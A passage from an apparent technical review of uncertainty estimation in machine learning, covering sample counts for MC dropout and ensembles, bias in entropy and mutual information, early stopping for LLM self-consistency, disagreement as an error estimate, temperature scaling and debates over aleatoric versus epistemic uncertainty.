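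Passes can all agree by chance, so unanimity is only limited evidence that disagreement is rare. If 10% of passes would differ from the majority prediction in the long run, the chance that ten passes all agree is still $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. When all T passes agree, the 95% upper bound on the long-run share that would differ is the p that solves $(1-p)^T = 0.05$. This is the largest share that would still leave a 5% chance of T unanimous passes.

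| Unanimous passes | Chance of this if 10% of passes dissent | 95% upper bound on dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 59 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 299 | almost 0 | 1% |

The bound is roughly 3/T once T is more than about 20. When all five networks in an ensemble agree, the 45% in the table means that up to 45% of further networks trained the same way might still disagree with them.

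The main practical reason to use averaged probabilities, when they are available, is that they are less noisy than labels drawn from them. The standard error of a class's average probability is $s/\sqrt{T}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of that probability from pass to pass. For a class with average $\mu$, $s^2$ is at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, and it reaches that maximum only if every pass gives the class a probability of 0 or 1. The passes over input C gave the first class a probability of either 0.55 or 0.45. Ten independent passes like these estimate the average with a standard error of 0.016, compared with 0.158 for ten drawn labels. Matching the precision of the probabilities would take about 1,000 labels.

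### Why entropy and mutual information come out low

Gal notes that the usual estimate of predictive entropy is biased, and that the bias shrinks as T grows. The direction is always downward. Entropy is a concave function, which means that the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. The averaged probabilities $\bar p$ from a few passes scatter around their long-run values $\mu$, so their entropy is on average too low:

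$$\mathbb{E}[H(\bar p)] \le H(\mu)$$

Predictive entropy estimated from a limited number of passes is too low on average, but expected entropy is a plain average over passes and has no such bias. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, so its estimate is too low by the same amount on average. The relative error is larger because mutual information is usually smaller than predictive entropy. The mutual information estimate from $T$ passes can't exceed $\log_2 T$ bits, so it is always zero with one pass and at most 2.32 bits with five networks, even over a thousand classes.

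Estimates of mutual information can vary widely when few passes disagree with the rest. For input B, nine passes were confident in one class and one was confident in the other. Suppose these are the long-run proportions, so that the true mutual information is 0.298 bits. A sample of ten passes then has none for the minority class 35% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. It has one 39% of the time, which gives the correct value, and two 19% of the time, which gives 0.49 bits. The average estimate over all possible samples is 0.255 bits, about 14% too low. The bias is smaller than the scatter here, so correcting it would still leave a poor estimate for any one input.

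For entropy computed from label counts there is a standard repair, the Miller–Madow correction. In nats, the bias is approximately

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_c)}{\mu_c}$$

where $\hat p_c$ is the share of labels in class $c$. That share has variance $\mu_c(1-\mu_c)/T$, and substituting it reduces the sum to $-(C-1)/(2T)$. The correction adds this amount back, counting only the $m$ classes that appear at least once:

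$$\hat H_{MM} = \hat H + \frac{m-1}{2T}$$

Dividing the added term by 0.693 converts it to bits. Nine labels of one class and one of another have an entropy of 0.469 bits, which the correction raises to 0.541. If the true probabilities are 90% and 10%, the true entropy is 0.469 bits, the plain estimate from ten labels averages 0.385, and the corrected one averages 0.432. The correction removes just over half of the bias, and the rest remains mainly because unanimous labels have $m = 1$ and receive no correction. The formula is also wrong for entropy computed from averaged probability vectors, because these vary less than label counts do, and if every pass gives the same vector, there is no bias to correct.

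Language models can give so many different answers that a small sample misses much of the probability. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, give the example of a model that answers "vatican" with probability 0.48 and "vatican city" with 0.32. A sample containing only these two leaves 0.2 for unseen answers. They used this missing probability as an uncertainty score on 500 trivia questions. It predicted wrong answers about as well as predictive entropy did, and it remained effective with a single sample, where it is one minus the probability of the answer drawn. The method requires token probabilities, including the probability that the answer ends where it does. Without the ending probability, "vatican" would seem to have probability 0.8, because that would include every longer answer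 starting with the same word.

Researchers often choose T by increasing it until the results stop changing. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 dropout passes for two-class problems and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain-tumour classification, tried 10 to 100 passes and counted a number as sufficient once adding more barely changed the average uncertainty. An average over many patients can stabilise with far fewer passes than any one patient's score, because the random errors cancel in the average. This test is therefore good for checking that the bias has become small, but if a system acts on each score separately, it is also necessary to measure how much the score varies when the passes are repeated. The best-known finding, that about 20 passes are enough, comes from tests of error rates and error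 detection across whole datasets.

### Stopping once the answer is settled

With a fixed number of passes, an easy input gets as much computation as a hard one. Much recent work on stopping early concerns self-consistency, the practice of asking a language model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a rule by Aggarwal and colleagues that uses only the counts of the two leading answers, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The rule starts by treating every value of the leader's true share of those two as equally likely. Given the counts, the share has a Beta$(v_1+1, v_2+1)$ distribution, and sampling stops when the probability that the share is above one half exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, four matching answers are enough, since they give a probability of $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%. If one answer differs, sampling continues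 until the count is six to one.

Early-stopping self-consistency is even simpler. It stops sampling when the last few answers all agree. In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with other rules on 80 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They generated 16 answers per question with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and applied every rule to the same answers.

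| Rule | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K answers used | MATH accuracy | MATH answers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 86.2% | 4 | 62.5% | 4 |
| Always 8 | 88.8% | 8 | 70.0% | 8 |
| Always 16 | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% | 16 |
| Last 2 agree | 88.8% | 2.8 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| Last 3 agree | 88.8% | 4.3 | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| Certified majority | 88.8% | 15.8 | 73.8% | 15.8 |

Waiting for three matching answers saved 73% of the samples on GSM8K and 62% on MATH with no loss of accuracy. Waiting for two matching answers was more accurate than always drawing four and used fewer samples, because it drew more of them on questions where the model's answers disagreed. The accuracies are imprecise, however, since the gap between 70.0% and 73.8% is only three questions.

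The certified rule saved almost no samples. It stops only when it can guarantee, up to a small chance of error, that the leading answer is the model's most probable one. This guarantee takes many samples because the rule checks after every answer, and each check is another chance to stop wrongly. Mouzouni proves a guarantee that holds for any number of possible answers, and at a 5% chance of error it requires at least 53 unanimous samples. A rule without the guarantee stopped sooner, using about 10 of 20 samples on average, but this was no saving over always taking ten. The guarantees also assume independent samples, and *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) explains that dependence disrupts the mathematical property behind them. Even a valid guarantee covers only which answer the model is most likely to give, and that answer can be wrong.

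Liu and colleagues' own rule can also return no answer when the leading answers are too close. On MATH, it left half of the questions unanswered and was right on 82.5% of the rest. A majority vote among the 16 answers would have been right on 26 of the 40 unanswered questions, so the rule discarded more correct answers than wrong ones.

These rules identify the most common answer, which takes far fewer samples than measuring how much the answers disagree. After four matching answers the vote variation ratio is 0, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate of differing answers is still 53%, so a system that stops there has a sensible majority answer but a nearly useless uncertainty score. Ciosek and colleagues instead stop when the score itself is precise enough. They maintain a probability distribution over the possible values of the entropy and draw more answers until its variance is small.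 (The inequality printed in their algorithm is reversed, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) Across their datasets, the method needed 59% as many answers as the standard estimate to detect false answers equally well.

Stopping early increases waiting time, because the system must finish each answer before it can apply the rule for requesting another. Generating answers in small batches is a compromise. Some methods save more samples by sharing a total among many questions. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes two that give more samples to the harder or more uncertain questions in a set, but a system that must answer each question as it arrives has no set of questions to compare.

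### Imitating many passes with one

According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), sampling generally gives better uncertainty estimates than methods that need less computation. The oldest substitute for sampling is ordinary dropout, which rescales the full network's units so that one pass approximates the average of all the thinned networks. Gal compared this with averaging 100 dropout passes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The extra passes lowered the error rate of three networks by between 0.05 and 0.24 percentage points, with the largest drop from 7.95% to 7.71%. In another network, with dropout after every layer, averaging passes worked well but the rescaled version did badly. Even a good approximation gives only the average prediction, so it can be used to estimate predictive entropy or the averaged variation ratio but not mutual information.

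Newer methods build the uncertainty into the network. Spectral-normalized neural Gaussian processes (SNGP) constrain the network so that inputs far from the training data stay far away in its internal representation, and then use a last layer whose uncertainty grows with that distance. Deterministic uncertainty methods measure the distance or density directly. Evidential networks and their relatives output a whole distribution over class probabilities. BatchEnsemble keeps several ensemble members but lets them share most of their weights. Gillis and Trappenberg compare the costs and rate the results:

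| Method | Training cost | Cost per prediction | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, T passes | 1 | T | medium | medium |
| Deep ensemble, M networks | M | M | high | high |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 | 1, batched | low | low |
| SNGP | slightly over 1 | 1 | medium to high | medium to high |
| Deterministic methods | slightly over 1 | 1 | high | medium to high |
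| Evidential and related | 1 | 1 | medium to high | medium |

Each resource figure is a multiple of what one ordinary network uses. The ratings are judgments drawn from studies with different networks and datasets, so small differences between ratings mean little. Deterministic methods still rate above MC dropout with a fraction of the compute at prediction time, which suggests that more passes don't always give better uncertainty estimates. BatchEnsemble rates low because its members are nearly identical, so their agreement carries little information.

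Most single-pass methods require changes to training, so they cannot be added to an existing model the way MC dropout can when the model already has dropout layers. The reliability of deterministic methods depends on the network's design and training. Basic evidential networks tend to be overconfident far from the training data. One remedy is to train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but how well this works depends on how closely those examples resemble the inputs the model later receives.

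Some of these methods can still produce many predictions with little computation. SNGP keeps a probability distribution over its last layer's outputs, so a program can run the body of the network once and then draw a hundred sets of class probabilities. Getting all three measures then takes about as much computation as one pass. However, the draws share one internal representation of the input, so if that representation leaves out the feature that makes an input unusual, no draw will reflect it.

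## Calibration: when disagreement equals the error rate

Unlike a model's error rate, the rate at which two passes disagree can be measured without labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, proved that the two rates are equal under a certain kind of calibration. Where that condition holds, a developer can estimate a classifier's error rate on new data by training it twice and counting disagreements. Under the same condition, with two classes, a vote variation ratio of 0.2 means the majority has a 20% chance of being wrong.

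### The theorem and its two-class proof

In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal noticed that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each one is wrong. These rates need not match. If each network errs on 10% of inputs, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs (if they make identical mistakes) to 20% (if they never err on the same input).

The theorem treats the prediction of each network that a training procedure could produce as one vote. Each pair of an input and a class has a share $q$, the fraction of these networks that vote for that class on that input. The votes satisfy class-aggregated calibration if, for every $q$, the class is correct in a fraction $q$ of the pairs with that share. If they do, the expected disagreement between two independently trained networks equals the expected error of one.

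With two classes the proof is short. Take the inputs on which a share $q$ votes for class 1, and suppose that class 1 is right on a fraction $q$ of them. Two networks disagree when the first votes for class 1 and the second for class 2, or the other way round:

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

One network errs when the true class is 1 and it votes for class 2, which has probability $q(1-q)$, or when the true class is 2 and it votes for class 1, which has probability $(1-q)q$. The total is again $2q(1-q)$. The error rate equals the disagreement rate for every value of $q$ because the true label is distributed like the vote of one more network, so the two rates are also equal when averaged over all inputs.

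Disagreement equals the error rate over groups of inputs, but usually not on a single input. In a two-class problem, if class 1 is correct for an input and a random network predicts it with probability $q$, the network errs with probability $1-q$. Two independently sampled networks disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which equals $1-q$ only when $q$ is 0.5 or 1.

A majority vote of the ensemble is more accurate than a random member. When $q$ is 0.8, two networks disagree 32% of the time and a single network is wrong equally often, but the majority always chooses class 1 and is wrong only 20% of the time, which equals the vote variation ratio. Pairwise disagreement therefore overestimates the error of a majority vote, even with perfect calibration.

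With more classes, let $s_c$ be the share of votes for class $c$. The chance that two networks disagree on an input is

$$1 - \sum_{c} s_c^2$$

which is never less than the vote variation ratio and never more than twice it. The pairwise score for language models described earlier, which gave 0.2 where Freeman's ratio gave 0.1, estimates this quantity when answers simply match or differ. Reading the vote variation ratio as the majority's error takes a slightly different condition here, namely that the top class is right as often as its vote share implies. Class-aggregated calibration does not guarantee this. A share of 40% may belong to the top class on one input and the runner-up on another, and errors in the two can cancel.

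### Error and disagreement in trained networks

Jiang and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and on 10,000 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also used PACS, which has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For PACS, they took networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, then trained them further on one style and tested them on every style.

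| Data | What differed between the networks | Error of one network | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | training images and starting weights | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | starting weights only | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| PACS, cartoons to art | random choices in training | 25.6% | 25.3% |
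| PACS, art to cartoons | random choices in training | 32.3% | 25.2% |
| PACS, photographs to cartoons | random choices in training | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| PACS, photographs to sketches | random choices in training | 71.8% | 25.0% |

On CIFAR-10 the disagreement and error rates were within about three percentage points of each other, even when both networks were trained on the same images. Sharing the training images lowered disagreement more than error, leaving a gap of almost nine points on CIFAR-100. The two rates were reasonably close for most of the PACS pairings, but they were far apart for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons and sketches. Those networks made many of the same mistakes, so their disagreement rate was only about a third of their error rate.

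The theorem also bounds the gap between disagreement and error when calibration is imperfect. The bound is the sum, over all vote shares, of the difference between the share and the fraction of classes with that share that are right, weighted by how common the share is. For 100 networks on CIFAR-10, the bound was between 0.04 and 0.10, roughly three to four times the actual gaps. For the shift from photographs to cartoons, it was 1.07, which is uninformative because two rates cannot differ by more than 1.

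The disagreement between a single pair of networks gave a rough estimate of the test error. Across CIFAR-10 networks with different training settings, the disagreement of one pair differed from the test error by 11% of the average of the two quantities, and using four pairs reduced this to 3%. Jiang and colleagues found the accuracy of one pair surprising, because the vote shares of two networks can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 and are badly calibrated. The theorem concerns the average over all networks that training could produce, so it does not by itself explain why the result from one pair is so close to that average.

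### Kirsch and Gal's reply

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gave a simpler proof that makes the result look less surprising. Suppose a model gives class $c$ the averaged probability $\bar p_c$ and chooses its answer by drawing a label from those probabilities. If the probabilities are correct, the answer is wrong with probability $1 - \sum_c \bar p_c^2$, which is also the chance that two drawn labels differ. Disagreement is therefore the error rate implied by the model's own probabilities, and the theorem means that this implied rate is right when the model is suitably calibrated. The theorem doesn't need an ensemble, since two labels drawn from the softmax probabilities of one calibrated network would do, as Jiang and colleagues also remark.

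One of Kirsch and Gal's examples shows that disagreement can be lower than the error rate when a model is not calibrated. Class A is correct 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 0.2 and gives class B 0.8. Two labels drawn from these probabilities differ with probability $1 - (0.2^2 + 0.8^2)$, or 32%. However, a drawn label is wrong 62% of the time, and the model's top class, B, is wrong 70% of the time.

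Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that the method is circular. Disagreement is useful for estimating error only when there are no labels, but checking the model's calibration on the new data requires labels. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a preprint of the reply. The alternative is to assume that calibration carries over from familiar data. Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They evaluated the networks on CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photographs of the same classes. They started with the images that had the lowest implied error, then added images with increasing disagreement and measured calibration at each step.

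Calibration worsened as disagreement rose, on all three of their measures and both sets of images, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet and PACS. The ensemble was thus least calibrated on the inputs where its members disagreed, where an estimate of the error matters most. The theoretical bound also becomes loose on those inputs.

In the experiment, test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two flattened out as disagreement rose. Kirsch and Gal accept this as a real regularity that the calibration theorem does not explain. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict when the regularity will fail. In the PACS results, disagreement was about 25% for both the shift from cartoons to art and the shift from photographs to sketches, but the error rates were 26% and 72%. A developer with only unlabelled data could not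 tell which case they were in from the disagreement rate alone. Labelling 200 randomly chosen inputs would distinguish the two, because it estimates an error rate near 25% with a standard error of about three percentage points.

Other methods for predicting accuracy without labels also have trouble with data that differs from the training data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them, including one based on agreement between models, using 1,444 trained models and 29 such datasets. Most worked well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural changes, such as a new camera location or image style.

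### What temperature scaling changes

The most common repair for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a positive number $\tau$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. Developers usually choose the temperature that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels in a held-out set.

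Temperature scaling divides all the scores in a pass by the same positive number. This leaves their order unchanged, so every pass keeps its top class and the vote variation ratio stays the same, even if each pass has its own temperature. Temperature scaling can therefore neither worsen nor improve the ratio's calibration. For example, if classes that receive 90% of the votes are right only 70% of the time, this will still be true after scaling.

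The other measures change, and so can how they rank inputs. In the earlier example, nine passes on input B give (0.95, 0.05) and one gives (0.05, 0.95). By comparison, every pass on a new input D gives (0.88, 0.12).

| Measure | B, τ = 1 | D, τ = 1 | B, τ = 2 | D, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote variation ratio | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Averaged variation ratio | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.249 | 0.270 |
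| Predictive entropy (bits) | 0.584 | 0.529 | 0.810 | 0.841 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.298 | 0 | 0.116 | 0 |

B is more uncertain than D at the original temperature but less uncertain at a temperature of 2, by both the averaged variation ratio and predictive entropy. The higher temperature moves all of D's passes towards an even split. It does the same to nine of B's, but B's dissenting pass becomes less sure of the second class, which offsets part of the change.

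Raising the temperature can increase or decrease mutual information. Suppose that half the passes over another input give the first class a probability of 99.97% and the other half give it 88%. The mutual information rises from 0.061 bits at a temperature of 1 to 0.093 bits at a temperature of 3, because softening moves the two probabilities away from certainty and further apart. Over the same range, B's mutual information falls from 0.298 to 0.057 bits, so the ranking of the two inputs reverses.

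With an ensemble, the developer must also decide where to apply the temperature. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) lists four options: apply none, calibrate each network before averaging, choose the temperature for the networks and their average jointly, or average first and calibrate the result. Calibrating each network separately tends to leave the ensemble underconfident. The top probability of an average can't exceed the average of the top probabilities, so averaging never raises confidence, but it usually raises accuracy. If each network's average confidence matches its accuracy, the ensemble's confidence will therefore usually be too low.

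Experiments support this argument. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reports that the best temperature for an ensemble was consistently lower than those for its members. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) found that choosing a separate temperature for each of four CIFAR-10 networks improved the calibration of each network but worsened that of the ensemble. Choosing one temperature for the whole ensemble worked better, though the gains were often modest and it could worsen the calibration of a graph classifier.

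According to *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020), applying a single temperature before or after averaging makes little difference to the quality of the probabilities, but the choice does affect the uncertainty measures. Scaling before averaging can change the ensemble's answer, as Fredsgaard and Schmidt note. If six passes give (0.55, 0.45) and four give (0.1, 0.9), the average favors the second class, but scaling each pass with a temperature of 0.1 changes the average to (0.53, 0.47), which favors the first. Scaling after averaging never changes the answer, and with two classes it also preserves the ranking of inputs by predictive entropy. However, it doesn't rescale the individual passes, which are needed to compute a matching expected entropy. If a program sharpens the average and then subtracts the expected entropy of the unscaled passes, the resulting "mutual information" can be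 negative.

To change the votes themselves, a developer has to change how the passes are generated, and for MC dropout the obvious setting to adjust is the dropout rate. In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for settings such as the dropout rate and layer sizes, using a training objective that adds a penalty for predictive entropy. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups. On an artificial two-class dataset of 1,000 points, the best search cut this error from 7.2% to 3.4%, with accuracy unchanged at 96.5%. The evidence is small-scale, and the penalty, as printed, encourages confidence in right and wrong predictions alike, so it might make an overconfident model worse.

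### Ranking errors and giving their probability

An uncertainty score can rank inputs well without its value being a probability of error, and a score that is a probability of error can still rank inputs poorly. Temperature scaling can improve the probabilities while making the ranking better or worse.

Equality between disagreement and error does not guarantee that disagreement ranks inputs well by error. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which 10% of networks predict class 0 on half of the inputs and 20% do so on the other half. Average disagreement is 25%. Suppose class 0 is correct on a quarter of the first half and never on the second. A random network's error is then also 25%, so the equality holds. But the majority prediction is class 1 on every input. It is wrong on 25% of the inputs with a vote variation ratio of 0.1 and on none of those with a ratio of 0.2, so the ratio ranks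 the two groups in the wrong order.

Of these measures, only the variation ratios can directly match an error rate. The averaged version matches it if the top averaged probability is calibrated, and the vote version matches it if the top vote share is calibrated. For inputs like A in the earlier example, the averaged version gives 40% and the vote version gives zero, so at most one can match the error rate. In Kirsch and Gal's experiment, averaged probabilities were better calibrated than votes, probably because a vote discards each network's own uncertainty.

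With two classes and calibrated probabilities, predictive entropy determines the averaged variation ratio, which equals the error rate. With more classes, inputs with the same entropy can have different error rates. Mutual information does not determine the error rate even with two classes and perfect calibration. It is zero both when every pass gives (0.6, 0.4) and when every pass gives (1, 0), but the error rate is 40% in the first case and zero in the second.

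A developer can convert any of these scores into an estimated error rate by measuring, on labelled data, how often the model is wrong at each score level. This method works for vote counts, to which temperature scaling can't be applied, and it preserves the ranking of inputs by uncertainty as long as the measured error rate rises with the score. The estimates hold only for data similar to the labelled set, which matters when choosing a threshold.

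Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, studied ranking separately from calibration. They simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members, kept each ensemble's answers fixed and varied only the score used to select 10% of cases for human review. Mutual information caught fewer errors than predictive entropy in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. In the simulation, some ambiguity moves all members in the same direction, and each member also has its own noise. Averaging more members removes the individual noise, so most of the remaining errors come from the shared ambiguity, which produces no disagreement.

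Bernardino and Aparicio also proved, for a simplified version of the ensemble, that the members' scatter provides less extra information about errors as the number of members $M$ grows, with this information shrinking at least as fast as $1/M$. So a larger ensemble can measure disagreement more precisely, but the disagreement becomes less useful for finding errors. The size of this loss depends on the assumed balance of shared and individual noise, and they tested no trained networks.

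### Vote shares of sampled answers

Each answer sampled from a language model counts as a vote, once answers with the same meaning are grouped. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share of the most common answer matches the chance that it is right. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. If the share of the most common answer is calibrated, the vote variation ratio equals that answer's error rate.

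Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly all the tests where they answered directly, whatever their size. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. If 70% of a model's answers shared one meaning but that meaning was right only 60% of the time in such cases, making those answers less likely would improve the model's text predictions. Training should make this correction if the model can estimate the spread of its own answers before it starts writing.

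After later training, disagreement often stopped matching the error rate. Models tuned to follow instructions were typically overconfident, so their vote variation ratios understated the error. One family of models stayed fairly well calibrated after training on example answers, but not after further training on preferences between answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect across six pairs of models. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and expected calibration error by 13.1%, and the standard chat format added another 2.7% to the calibration error.

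Step-by-step reasoning can cause the opposite error, making the vote variation ratio overstate the risk. When base models reasoned before answering grade-school mathematics problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the votes was much lower than its accuracy. This is probably because such a model cannot estimate the spread of its final answers before it has worked through the problem.

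The sampling temperature affects the votes here because the software draws each answer at random, whereas it does not affect top-class votes. If a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. The most likely answer stays the same, but the expected share of dissenting votes rises from 20% to 33%. A vote share calibrated at one temperature will therefore usually be miscalibrated at another.

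## Whether mutual information isolates what the model has not learned

In Bernardino and Aparicio's simulation, mutual information caught fewer errors than predictive entropy. That would be no defect if mutual information measured only epistemic uncertainty, because ambiguous inputs cause errors too. The standard interpretation gives it exactly this role. It rearranges the definition of mutual information into a sum:

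$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) + I$$

Predictive entropy, on the left of the equation, counts as total uncertainty. On the right, expected entropy counts as the aleatoric part and mutual information as the epistemic part. Nobody disputes the equation, but critics question whether the two terms on the right really measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### The case for the standard reading

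Suppose that each pass uses weights drawn from a Bayesian model's posterior, and that one candidate setting of the weights is the true one. Unlimited data would identify that setting. All the passes would then agree, mutual information would be zero, and the remaining entropy would be due entirely to ambiguity. Before the data arrive, expected entropy estimates the entropy that will remain, averaged over the posterior, and mutual information estimates the reduction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that, under these assumptions, the two estimates have the smallest expected squared error under the posterior.

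The argument for mutual information is also practical. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) describes BALD's main benefit over entropy as its handling of uneven noise. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses mutual information because of its conceptual basis and practical record, but acknowledges that it has drawbacks and that the two kinds of uncertainty often do not separate cleanly.

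### A coin of unknown bias

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) raised the best-known objections in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. One of their counterexamples can be restated with a coin. Ann knows nothing about the coin and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Ben knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and considers these equally likely. Both give heads an average probability of one half, so predictive entropy is 1 bit for each of them.

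Each coin that Ben considers possible has an entropy of zero, so his expected entropy is zero. Ann's is the average of the two-class entropy $h(\theta)$ over every possible probability $\theta$:

$$\int_0^1 h(\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

| Belief about the coin | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: any bias | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
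| Ben: two heads or two tails | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Ann is as ignorant as she can be, so Wimmer and colleagues would expect a measure of epistemic uncertainty to reach its maximum for her. Mutual information instead reaches its maximum for Ben, who knows much more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance.

The figures do make sense as the expected information gain from one label, which is what mutual information measures. Ben learns everything about his coin from a single toss, a gain of 1 bit, while Ann learns only that some biases are now more likely than others. Mutual information therefore gives less weight to ignorance that would take many labels to remove.

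Mutual information can also poorly predict what many labels would achieve. Ann's is 0.28 bits whether her coin is fair or has two heads. If the coin is fair, unlimited tosses will leave her predictive entropy at 1 bit, so none of her uncertainty was reducible, but if it has two heads, her predictive entropy will fall to zero, so all of it was reducible. Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this kind of error in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, using models simple enough for exact calculation and between 1 and 1,000 observations. Mutual information was closer to the true gain in knowledge about the parameters from one more observation than to the long-run fall in predictive entropy. They suggest that this explains why BALD is useful for choosing labels even though it can badly misjudge how much uncertainty is reducible.

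Expected entropy has the same weakness. Ann's is 0.72 bits, but the true entropy of her coin could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, so the "aleatoric" figure partly reflects her ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues use this to question whether total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If total and epistemic uncertainty share a scale and are both at its maximum when the learner knows nothing, subtracting one from the other gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even for a noisy process.

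They also object that mutual information depends on where the probabilities lie as well as on how far apart they are. If half the passes give a class 0.4 and half give it 0.6, mutual information is 0.029 bits. With 0.8 and 1 the gap is the same, but mutual information is 0.108 bits. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, defend this behavior. They show that, when the passes differ only moderately, mutual information in nats is approximately

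$$I \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_c)}{2\bar p_c}$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(p_c)$ is the variance of the probability of class $c$ from pass to pass. Dividing by the average probability gives more weight to disagreement about unlikely classes. Toure and Stephens consider this desirable, because the probability of a rare class cannot vary much in absolute terms, and a measure based on variance alone could overlook disagreement about a rare but dangerous disease.

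Mutual information cannot fall when a learner's beliefs spread out around an unchanged average. Such a spread leaves predictive entropy the same and, because entropy is concave, cannot raise expected entropy. Wimmer and colleagues state that mutual information can fall in this case, so one of their formal objections fails.

### How the sampling method changes the split

Wimmer and colleagues also looked for these problems in trained models. They compared ensembles of ten networks with the Laplace approximation, which draws weights from a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network. When they increased the training data from 1% to 100% of the available images, expected entropy fell in three of four cases, even though it is supposed to measure uncertainty that more data cannot reduce.

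In another experiment, classifiers were trained to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested on shapes closer and closer to a square. A near-square is ambiguous, so the aleatoric part of the uncertainty should rise. It roughly did when the weights came from an ensemble, but when they were sampled from a Laplace approximation, most of the increase in uncertainty appeared as mutual information.

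Sampled predictions can also agree when the model has not learned the task. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, trained 100 classifiers that shared everything but their last layer. In some runs, long training removed nearly all the differences between the classifiers. Mutual information then approaches zero, whether or not they have learned the task.

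### Which model predicts, and what stands in for the truth

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, trace the disagreements to two assumptions that the standard formula leaves unstated. They start from the cross-entropy between the probabilities $p$ of the model that makes the prediction and the true probabilities $q$:

$$-\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c\log_2 q_c = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

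They call the entropy $H(p)$ aleatoric and the Kullback–Leibler divergence epistemic. The predicting model may be one fixed network, the average of the passes, or a pass chosen at random. The true probabilities are unknown, so each measure approximates them with a single other network, the average, or each pass in turn. Pairing the three predicting models with the three approximations gives nine measures.

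The table shows how much the choice of measure matters for input B from the earlier example, which had nine passes of (0.95, 0.05) and one of (0.05, 0.95). It gives the epistemic part in bits for six of the nine measures, using one of the nine agreeing passes as the fixed network.

| Model that predicts | The average stands in for the truth | Each pass in turn stands in for the truth |
|---|---|---|
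| One fixed network | 0.062 | 0.382 |
| The average of the passes | 0 | 0.390 |
| A randomly chosen pass | 0.298 (mutual information) | 0.688 (pairwise divergence) |

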